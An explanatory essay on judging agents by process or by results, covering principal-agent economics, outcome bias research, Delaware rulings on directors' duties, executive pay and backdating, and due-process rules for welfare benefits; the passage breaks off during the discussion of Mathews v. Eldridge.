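# Judging agents by process or by results: evidence from human institutions and what it implies for AI agents

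## Two ways to judge someone who acts for others

People rely on others to do much of what they want done. Directors run companies for shareholders, surgeons operate on patients, and factories handle dangerous chemicals under a regulator's supervision. Economists call someone who acts on behalf of another person or body, or under its authority, an agent, and they call that other person or body the principal. An agent may be a person, a firm or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a human approving each one.

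A principal who uses a process rule judges an agent only by the steps it took, while one who uses an outcome rule judges it only by the results. Suppose a householder goes away for August and asks a neighbour to look after the tomato plants. "Water them every second evening" is a process rule, and a neighbour who does so has done the job even if the plants die. "Keep them alive" is an outcome rule, and a neighbour who forgets the plants for a fortnight still satisfies it if rain keeps them alive.

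*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the pure forms in much the same way and observes that most real systems mix them. A hybrid system judges both steps and results, or lets one excuse the other. For instance, the householder might forgive dead plants after seeing a complete watering chart.

Whether to judge an agent by process or by results matters because good results don't always follow from careful work, or bad results from careless work. The principal can seldom see how careful the agent was. Results and visible steps are both evidence of care, but either can be poor evidence.

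### From prescribed steps to payment for harm

Most rules fall somewhere between telling people what steps to take and holding them liable for harm. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 chapter by a body that advises the US government on science, sorts safety rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to an accident or the accident as a whole. The main possibilities are listed below, ordered from rules about steps to rules about harm.

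| What the rule judges | The neighbour | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Water every second evening | Fit a particular type of valve |
| The agent's own risk plan | Write a plan for heat and pests, and follow it | Analyse the hazards, write a safety plan, revise it regularly |
| Performance on a test | The soil is damp when a friend calls to check | An electrical part passes a test of shock resistance |
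| Results in use | The plants stay healthy all month | Sulphur dioxide emissions stay below a limit |
| Payment for harm | Pay for every plant that dies | An offshore operator pays for an oil spill |

A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own plan for controlling risk. Such rules count here as process rules, because a firm can comply in full and still have an explosion. Some regulators call them "performance-based" because the firm picks its own safety measures, but the National Academies point out that they still prescribe actions, since they tell managers how to manage. Payment for harm can also depend on conduct. Under negligence, an agent pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

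Towards the harm end of the line, the agent has more freedom to find a cheaper or better method, and the overseer has to check different things. An inspector can verify a valve at a glance but must understand the plant to judge a risk plan, and a small firm may have nobody able to write one. Emissions limits depend on instruments that can be expensive or unreliable. Liability needs little inspection beforehand, yet it can still affect daily routine, as when maintenance staff put out wet-floor signs because someone might slip and sue. Regulators therefore combine designs. The National Academies note that they tend to use rules requiring management systems alongside narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk.

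### Luck in results

Noise is the part of a result that the agent did not control. Suppose, for example, that careful agents fail at a task 10% of the time and careless agents 20% of the time, and that an overseer initially considers an agent equally likely to be either. If 100 of each attempt the task, the careful agents produce 10 failures and the careless ones 20, so a single failure makes it 67% likely that the agent was careless. An overseer who punishes every failure will punish a careful agent one time in three. A success is even weaker evidence. The group produces 170 successes, 90 of them from careful agents, so a single success raises the probability that the agent was careful only from 50% to 53%.

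Observing more tasks makes it easier to tell careful agents from careless ones, but only slowly. Over ten tasks, a careless agent still has a 38% chance of failing at most once, and a careful agent has a 26% chance of failing at least twice. Over a hundred tasks, the careful agent fails about 10 times and the careless one about 20. The best cutoff is then to judge an agent careless if it fails 15 or more times, which wrongly condemns about 7% of careful agents and clears about 8% of careless ones. Those error rates are tolerable for many purposes, but they assume a hundred comparable tasks with independent outcomes and an agent who behaves the same way throughout.

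Rare disasters are much harder to judge by results. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a rule of thumb for complications they had never seen. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. If each case goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without severing a bile duct can rule out a rate above 1%, but not a lower one.

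The figure is an upper limit, so it is too pessimistic to use as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this and adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. But even with a better estimate, a clean record is weak evidence of care when disasters are rare. If careful operators cause a disaster once in 100,000 tasks and careless ones once in 10,000, a thousand clean tasks raise the probability that an operator is careful only from 50% to about 52%. If a disaster then happens, the probability that the operator is careless rises to about 90%, but the harm has already been done.

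In the long dispute that Patil and colleagues report, those who favour process rules say it is unfair and wasteful to hold people to account for what they cannot control. Those who favour outcome rules reply that what counts as uncontrollable is not fixed, and that people under pressure for results find ways to control it. For example, a neighbour who must pay for dead tomatoes may rig up a hose on a timer, and a heatwave is then no longer an excuse. This reply seems right, but it applies only where the agent has time and means to reduce the noise, and it doesn't help decide whether a particular failure was bad luck.

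### Outcome bias

People also infer more from results than they should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

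The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with money, in which a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a man who took the safe $200 lower when they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

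Baron and Hershey tested only twenty students on the bypass case. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger gap. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, but still showed the bias. In the replication, most people thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 leaned toward saying that outcomes should not, and these people also rated the successful decision higher.

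Baron and Hershey say that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. The overseer in the arithmetic above cannot see how much care the agent took, and so learns something real from each failure. In the roulette case the evaluator already knows everything relevant, so the result adds nothing. The error is to carry the habit of judging by results from the first situation into the second. It matters most for courts and inquiries, which often learn a good deal about the decision and always know how it ended.

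### Checks that almost everyone passes

Judging the steps avoids much of this luck, provided that the overseer can see the steps that matter. Often the overseer sees only a record of them. Suppose careful agents pass a paperwork check 95% of the time and careless agents 90%. If there are 100 of each, 185 pass, and 95 of those are careful, so a pass raises the probability that an agent is careful from 50% to about 51%.

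Five careful agents and ten careless ones fail the check, so a fail makes carelessness 67% likely, just as a failed task did in the earlier example. But fails are rare, so an overseer mostly sees passes and learns little from them. Ten passes in a row would raise the probability of care to 63% if each were independent evidence. They rarely are, because a careless agent who has learned to fill in the form once can fill it in ten times.

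Such a check is weak because careful and careless agents pass it at similar rates. A high pass rate on its own doesn't show whether a check is weak. If half of all agents were careful, and careful agents passed 95% of the time and careless ones 30%, an agent that passed would be 76% likely to be careful. To separate agents this well, a check has to require something a careless agent finds hard to supply, and this usually takes more work than reading a form.

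### The informativeness principle

Both sorts of evidence are flawed, but the standard advice in economics is to use both whenever each adds something. It comes from Bengt Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Moral hazard arises when one party's hidden choices affect risks that another party shares. Holmström considered an agent whose effort the principal cannot observe, where the payoff depends on both effort and chance. Paying the agent by results encourages effort, but it also exposes the agent to chance, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. The best contract balances the incentive to work against the risk the agent bears.

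In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gave a simple version with two levels of effort, high and low. The best pay s after any given result satisfies

1/u′(s) = λ + μ(1 − L/H)

Here u′(s) is the value to the agent of a little more money, and H and L are the probabilities of that result under high and low effort. The constant λ sets the general level of pay so that the agent accepts the job. The constant μ is larger when effort is harder to induce. If the agent has logarithmic utility, a common assumption about people who dislike risk, the left-hand side equals the pay.

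With the earlier numbers, and careful work as high effort, L/H is 20/10 after a failure, so pay is λ − μ. After a success it is 80/90, so pay is λ + μ/9. The contract therefore combines a large penalty for the uncommon result, which suggests carelessness, with a small bonus for the common one, which is weak evidence either way. Holmström notes that the best contract has the form it would have if the principal were a statistician weighing evidence, even though the principal in the model already knows what the agent will choose, because the contract makes that choice worthwhile.

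This leads to the informativeness principle, under which an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it reveals something about the agent's action that the existing signals do not. Noise alone is no reason to ignore a signal, and Holmström concluded that even very casual supervision can benefit both sides. The weak paperwork check is informative in this sense. An agent who fails the task has a 67% probability of having been careless. If the task and check results are independent once the agent's level of care is fixed, also failing the check raises that probability to 80%. Passing the check lowers it only to 65%, so on these numbers a pass should do little to excuse the failed task.

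The principle also implies that a contract should ignore information that doesn't help in judging the agent's conduct. If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the insured householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the householder's precautions. Holmström showed that if an investigation finds that a machine broke down in a part outside the repairman's control, the repairman should receive more than if the fault lay in a part he looks after. The principal can save money by investigating the agent's conduct only after a sufficiently bad result, or at random. If the check is precise enough and the penalties are heavy enough, even a small chance of inspection will do.

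*Moral hazard and observability* proves that an informative signal has some value but does not show how much, which matters because gathering signals costs money. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found conditions under which the gains from a more precise measure fall towards zero, which could justify leaving some luck in an agent's pay. Holmström also warned against filtering luck out mechanically. Removing the effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would distort investment decisions that ought to depend on the oil price, even though it looks fair. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* nonetheless reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result on moral hazard, and that it has influenced executive pay, insurance and regulation.

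### Rewarded work and unrewarded work

The 1979 model has a single task, but most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that were tested and drop whatever was not, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

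In the model an agent divides effort between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a share α of each measured result. When tasks do not affect one another, the best share for a task is

α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²)

B′ is the value to the principal of a little more effort, r the agent's dislike of risk, C″ how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² the noise in the measure. As in the older theory, the agent receives the full value of the extra effort when there is no noise, and a smaller share as the noise grows.

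Suppose now that the tasks compete for the same hours and the principal cannot measure one of them at all. A teacher will spend the next hour on whichever task earns more, so she will keep doing both only if an extra hour on either earns the same reward. The unmeasured task cannot be rewarded, so the measured one must not be either, and the best contract is a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this can hold even when the measure is perfectly accurate and the agent does not mind risk. The noise and multitask arguments are therefore separate objections to outcome rules, and better measurement of the same task answers only the first.

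The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage, out of interest or habit. A teacher who does nothing without a bonus will not teach curiosity under any contract of this sort. The second is that the tasks compete for the agent's effort. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, rewarding test scores helps both, and the best reward for scores is larger.

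Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two ways to keep agents from neglecting unmeasured tasks. A principal can split the job, giving measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. Or it can restrict what the agent may do with the time, which makes neglect less attractive. They regard such restrictions as substitutes for incentives where performance is hard to assess, which gives process rules a purpose beyond supplying evidence. Pay in the fast-food trade fits the theory. Franchisees, who own their outlets and so bear the long-run costs of neglecting them, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive pay. This pattern could have other causes.

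The same logic applies to judging steps. If an overseer rewards complete records, and keeping them takes time away from doing good work, the agent has a reason to spend that time on records.

### Forms of gaming

Gaming a measure means improving it without improving what it stands for. This differs from shifting effort towards the measured task, which at least produces more of something the principal wanted. Five forms of gaming recur across very different institutions. Which form benefits the agent depends a lot on where the rule falls in the range from rules about steps to rules about harm.

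The crudest method is to fake the record. The neighbour ticks the watering chart without doing the watering. Holmström recalls that powerful bonuses led some managers at the American bank Wells Fargo to sell phony accounts. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, in 1989 a school caught a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, giving pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

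An agent can also improve its record without falsifying it by choosing easy cases. A neighbour who must answer for dead plants may offer to mind the cactus and decline the tomatoes. In the earlier arithmetic, a careless agent who takes only tasks half as likely to fail as usual will show the same 10% failure rate as a careful agent with an ordinary workload. An agent can instead reclassify results after the event. If a plant dies, the neighbour can record it as diseased before August began, which lowers the count of failures without keeping any more plants alive.

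An agent that performs only when tested can pass checks made at known times. If the friend always visits on Sundays, the agent can keep the soil damp on Sundays and neglect it the rest of the week. Surprise visits are a partial defence, but only while the agent cannot tell the day of a visit from any other day.

Payment for harm is harder to game in these ways, because a victim has a strong reason to report the loss. But the agent can still escape payment. Economists and lawyers call an agent judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. A firm with $10 million in assets that might cause $100 million of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount, so it has less reason to take care. The National Academies list bankruptcy and insurance among the practical limits on liability, along with firms' tendency to believe that the accident will not happen to them. They doubt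 that liability is acceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

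## Company directors, judged by how they decided

Company directors decide whether to sell the business, borrow heavily or enter a new market. Luck strongly affects how these decisions turn out, and the losses can far exceed what the directors own. American courts therefore judge directors almost entirely by how they decided. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has the most influential corporate law. Its Court of Chancery hears shareholders' suits without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears the appeals.

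### The business judgment rule

When shareholders challenge a business decision, the court starts by presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith, and honestly believed that the decision was best for the company. This presumption is called the business judgment rule, and Chandler (2009) states it in its standard form in *In Re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. To win, shareholders must overturn the presumption, and proof that the company lost money is not enough to do that.

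A shareholder can overcome the business judgment rule by showing that the directors were disloyal, as when they had a personal stake in the deal, or that they acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a known duty to act. Otherwise the shareholder must show that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Delaware judges describe gross negligence as reckless indifference, or conduct outside the bounds of reason.

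If the presumption stands, the court leaves the decision alone. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors are not liable merely because a judge thinks their decision was "stupid" or even "egregious", as long as they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. The one narrow exception is waste, an exchange so lopsided that no sensible business person could think the company got fair value.

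If a plaintiff rebuts the presumption, the directors generally have to prove that the deal was entirely fair. JD Supra describes this as Delaware's most stringent standard, since it requires both a fair price and a fair process. Under this hybrid standard, the judge does examine what the company got, but only after the plaintiff has shown that something was wrong with the directors' loyalty, good faith or care.

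### A high price after a two-hour meeting

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Justice Horsey's 1985 majority opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court, concerned the sale of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was nearing the retirement age of 65. He arrived at a price of $55 a share by calculating how much debt a buyer could repay from the company's cash flow, rather than what the company was worth. He then suggested that price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed and demanded an answer within three days.

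Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no documents to study, and he did not tell them that the $55 was his own idea or how he had reached it. The finance chief said that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, and nobody asked him why. The board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

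The court found the directors grossly negligent, judging their decision mainly on what they could have known that Saturday. They had a reasonable defence based on results. The price of $55 was $17 above the market price of $38, holders of nearly 70% of the shares voted for the sale, and a three-month search for other buyers ended without a standing rival bid. But the board itself had believed for years that the market undervalued the company, so a premium over the market price did not show that $55 was fair. The agreement also made it hard for rivals to bid.

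The directors settled for $23.5 million. Insurance covered $10 million, and Pritzker, who thought the ruling was wrong, paid the rest. Two of the five judges dissented. One, John McNeilly, accepted the majority's account of the business judgment rule but thought the board had satisfied it, given its experience and its test of the market.

### Billions lost after regular meetings

The result at Citigroup was far worse. The bank had invested heavily in securities built from subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit), and in January 2008 it announced a further write-down of $18.1 billion and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Shareholders sued, listing warnings they said the board had ignored. These included a May 2005 newspaper column in which the economist Paul Krugman saw signs of a housing bubble in its last stages, and the later failures of several subprime lenders.

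Chandler dismissed all the claims except one for waste, over a multimillion-dollar package for the departing chief executive. The shareholders did not dispute that Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and said its audit and risk committee met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The warnings were mostly public news about the housing market. Directors who knew of them and carried on might have made a bad bet, but that did not suggest they had knowingly neglected their duties. Chandler added that a huge loss can happen because directors assessed the risk poorly or because they assessed it well and were unlucky, and that a court looking back can almost never tell which.

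Twelve meetings are weak evidence of good oversight, since a board that never questioned the traders could also have met twelve times. But Chandler did not need strong evidence, because the shareholders had to allege specific facts pointing to bad faith before the case could proceed, and they had none. The ruling found only that the complaint gave insufficient reason to think the directors had deliberately failed to watch the bank's risks, so it does not establish that they watched them well.

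The law had also changed between the two cases. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, the Trans Union ruling made the price of directors' liability insurance rise sharply. In 1986 Delaware's legislature passed a statute that lets shareholders approve an exculpation clause in the company's charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing breaches of the law or improper personal gain. The vast majority of Delaware companies now have one. Citigroup had one, so its shareholders had to allege bad faith.

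Open Casebook calls *Van Gorkom* the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care, and doubts that they would do so on the same facts today, even without a clause shielding directors from such damages. Courts can still block a careless deal before it closes, but disinterested directors who break the process rule applied to Trans Union's board now face little risk of paying damages.

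### The duty to monitor

Shareholders sometimes complain that a board did nothing while employees broke the law. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. Allen went further in *Caremark*, where he had to decide whether to approve a settlement after the company's employees had allegedly broken a federal ban on payments for patient referrals. He wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable reporting system.

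The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Such a knowing failure is bad faith, so an exculpation clause does not protect them. Allen thought this was possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on, and for two decades most such claims failed early.

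*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company replied that it had safety manuals and had undergone government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The court considered food safety central to the business of a company that makes only ice cream.

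In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and the directors did not treat the first crash as a reason to look into safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

In these cases the judges looked for a reporting system and signs that the board used it, but did not assess whether the system was any good. A company can do much to meet this standard by creating a committee and putting safety on the agenda. Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. One accident can't show that a committee is useless, but it does show that an aircraft can be unsafe even when the board has taken steps to meet its duty to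 monitor.

### Why courts avoid judging results

Judges defend the business judgment rule partly as protection against hindsight, since outcome bias makes a decision that lost money look worse than it did when the directors made it. Judging by process reduces this problem but does not remove it. A judge who knows that the housing market collapsed may also find the warnings more obvious, and the board's discussion of them more superficial, than they seemed in 2006.

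Another argument is that directors who can be held liable for failures may reject risks that shareholders want them to take. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning a company $100 million and a 40% chance of losing it $100 million. On average it gains $20 million. An investor with equal stakes in fifty companies, each with an independent project of this kind, will lose overall only about 6% of the time, and so wants all fifty to go ahead. A director of one of these companies might own 0.1% of it and have $5 million of other wealth. She would gain or lose $100,000 on her shares. If a court would also take her $5 million after one failure in ten, the project would cost her $180,000 on average, and she would vote against it. Allen made this argument in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), noting that directors of public companies get a tiny part of the gains but could be liable for the whole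 loss.

The argument works for ordinary commercial risks, but it assumes that losses are independent and that shareholders bear them. Neither was quite true of the subprime crisis, in which many banks lost money together. The second assumption fails completely when contaminated ice cream kills customers, whose loss can't be offset by gains at other companies. This may be the best reason to treat Blue Bell differently from Citigroup, although courts usually distinguish legal compliance from business risk instead.

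Allen also thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions. This argument is less convincing on its own, since courts routinely judge surgeons and engineers with the help of expert witnesses. However, an expert can compare a particular operation with established surgical practice, and there is no established practice for deciding whether to sell a railcar company to a particular buyer at a particular time.

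### Minutes, advisers and fairness opinions

The main objection to the rule is that it leads boards to buy evidence of care. A common example is a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank states that the price of a deal is fair. Horsey wrote that the law did not require one, and that a company's own managers often know its value better than outsiders do. But a bank's letter is an easy way to show that the directors informed themselves, so boards bought them after the decision, which critics nicknamed the "Investment Banker's Relief Act of 1985".

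Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song found in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (2009) that 80% of companies being sold obtained one of these letters, as did 37% of buyers. Buyers with a letter paid lower premiums, which suggests that the advice had some value. Yet their share prices did about 2.3% worse when they announced the deal. Boards may seek a letter mainly when they expect trouble, so the figures cannot show whether the letters made deals better or worse. But they are consistent with the suspicion that some boards buy a letter to protect themselves.

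When nearly every seller has a fairness opinion, having one does little to separate careful boards from careless ones, just like the paperwork check that 90% of careless agents pass. The same is true of minutes and slide decks, which a modern board would have even if it wanted to approve a deal without thinking about it. The absence of these documents would be much more informative. Trans Union's board had no fairness opinion and no documents about the deal in front of it, and even a court with no view on the price could see that something had gone wrong.

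If the threat of damages had made boards much more careful, removing it in 1986 should have hurt shareholders. Studies of share prices around the change have found different effects, and Vahan Janjigian and Paul Bolster (1990) found no statistically significant one. This is some evidence against a large benefit from liability for carelessness. But share prices reflect what investors expected rather than how boards later behaved, and nearly every company adopted a clause, which soon left few companies without one for comparison. How the rule affects the quality of decisions is still mostly a matter of argument.

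### A safe harbour for conflicts of interest

Courts had long been stricter about conflicts of interest. When a company made a deal with a shareholder powerful enough to control it, judges examined both the price and the process unless an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had each approved the deal. Delaware changed this in March 2025 with a statute known as SB 21. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, either approval is now enough, unless the controlling shareholder is taking the company private.

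SB 21 provides a safe harbour, a provision that protects an agent from liability if it followed a stated procedure. According to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*, a court can neither block a deal nor award damages over it if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. An informed and uncoerced vote of disinterested shareholders has the same effect. Judges now review only the process in many deals that they used to test for a fair price. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in February 2026.

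The statute also strengthens the presumption that a director is disinterested once the board of a listed company has found that director independent under stock exchange rules. The Court of Chancery applied this presumption in *Dodiya v. Franklin* in August 2026. One director had earned more than $12 million over about a decade working for another board member who had an interest in the deal. The court did not think this job, which had ended in 2014, was enough to rebut the presumption.

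*Dodiya* concerned the sale of Whole Earth Brands to an investment vehicle controlled by the chief executive's father. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, the chief executive leaked his family an internal analysis valuing the company at $9.73 a share when the market price was $3.84. The board discovered the leak and asked him to promise not to share more. He refused and resigned as chief executive, but stayed on as a director. The board then sent him confidential papers from the committee negotiating with his father.

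The sale went through at $4.875, 56% above the earlier market price but half the internal valuation. As with Trans Union, the premium looked generous mainly because people compared the price with the market price. The Delaware Court of Chancery found it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, so the safe harbour did not apply. But it added that losing the safe harbour did not make anyone liable, and it dismissed the claims against all five outside directors because of the exculpation clause. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) reports that the judge thought the board's inadequate precautions pointed to a lack of care, not to bad faith. Claims remain only against the former chief executive and a director who had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract. Trans Union's directors had faced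 damages after a similar premium and a finding of gross negligence.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, planned to restructure its shares so that its founders would keep voting control, and a special committee of directors approved the plan. In autumn 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked it. The court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

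In the opinion article *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026) object that the directors had done what the statute required. The judge, Travis Laster, accepted that the directors were independent and not negligent, and saw "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort". Tian and Sonnenfeld argue that bad faith has always meant knowingly neglecting a duty, and that Laster inferred it from slight evidence such as the board's use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper. If judges can infer bad faith this way, boards cannot rely on the safe harbour.

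Tian is right that a safe harbour is little use if nobody can tell when it applies. But a committee that only wants to please the founders can hire advisers and hold meetings as easily as one that bargains hard. If these outward signs always settle the question, the statute will protect both committees. If courts look behind the signs, they have to infer motives, and such inferences are often uncertain and leave room for the hindsight that the business judgment rule was supposed to keep out. Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reported on 19 November that Cloudflare has asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan.

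Shareholders may also find it harder to learn what happened behind the formal record. SB 21 strictly defined which company records they may inspect. The Delaware Supreme Court separately held that the advertising company The Trade Desk did not have to give directors' emails to a shareholder investigating its move to Nevada, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*. When shareholders can see fewer of these messages, a case depends more on minutes, which a board approves knowing that a court may read them.

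### Executives paid by results

The same companies use outcome rules for their executives, who typically receive much of their pay in bonuses, shares and stock options. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so it becomes valuable if the shares rise. In principle, such pay gives executives a reason to make good decisions that no court could identify, but it also rewards them for results that are due to chance.

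Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how much chief executives' pay depends on luck in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). They began with large American oil companies, whose fortunes depend on a world oil price that no single chief executive controls. When a company's shareholders became 1% richer for any reason, the chief executive's pay rose by just under 0.4%. When the gain came from the oil price, pay rose by about 0.35%. Pay therefore responded to luck almost as strongly as to performance in general. They found similar results in a wider group of companies, using exchange rates and industry-wide ups and downs as measures of luck.

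Some pay for luck may be sensible, given Holmström's warning about filtering the oil price out of oil executives' pay. Rival firms may also bid more for managers during a boom. But these explanations do not easily account for the further finding that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. This suggests that executives are paid more for luck where nobody on the board has much of their own money at stake.

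Options also let companies fake the record. Suppose the shares trade at $40 today but stood at $30 three weeks ago. If the company writes the earlier date on today's grant, the executive can buy at $30 and is $10 a share ahead before doing any work, or $1 million on 100,000 options. Randall Heron and Erik Lie looked for signs of this practice, known as backdating, in share prices. They found that prices regularly fell just before the recorded grant dates and rose just after, which should not happen if the dates are genuine.

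In August 2002 new rules required companies to report grants to top executives within two business days. Heron and Lie (2007) found that the pattern became much weaker afterwards and disappeared for grants reported within one day. *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (Heron and Lie, 2009) estimated that 13.6% of all grants between 1996 and 2005 were backdated or manipulated. Among grants made at the market price and not on a fixed schedule, the share fell from 23% before the new rules to 10% after them. These estimates come from price patterns, so they do not identify which grants were false. They do indicate that a simple reporting deadline prevented a good deal of cheating by leaving companies very few past dates to choose from. Some of the remaining cheating was possible because companies filed late.

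## Government decisions about benefits, judged by due process

American courts supervise benefit agencies much as they supervise corporate boards, by asking how the officials decided. They do so even though a family that loses its welfare payments by mistake cannot spread the loss, as a shareholder can by investing in many companies. The Constitution forbids government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts take this to mean, at a minimum, that officials must tell people the case against them and give them a chance to answer it.

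### A hearing before the money stops

The U.S. Supreme Court decided what due process meant for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents had sued after officials stopped their payments or threatened to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused treatment for drug addiction. He said he did not use drugs, and the city resumed his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

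After the residents sued, the city introduced a procedure. Before stopping payments, a caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient and persuade a supervisor. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could submit a written statement. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

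The Court held that this was not enough, because people who live on welfare may have nothing to eat while they wait. Before stopping payments, the agency had to explain its reasons in good time and hold a hearing where the recipient could speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide only on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. Recipients had to be able to speak for themselves because many could not write well enough to argue a case on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could hardly be trusted to present their side.

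Justice Hugo Black dissented, mainly because he thought the judges were making law, a job the Constitution leaves to Congress. He thought nothing in the Constitution's text required such hearings. He also objected to the cost, since the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible and often could not get the money back. The majority conceded that these recipients probably had too little for the government to recover. Black also predicted that officials would respond by investigating applicants more thoroughly before paying them anything, so some needy people would wait longer for help.

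### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to require the same hearing for disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the decision. George Eldridge had received benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disputed this in writing, and his benefits stopped. He could get a hearing later, but the whole appeal took more than a year.

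The Court said that judges should consider the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It did not write a formula, but the test amounts to requiring a safeguard when

private interest × reduction in the probability of error > cost of the safeguard

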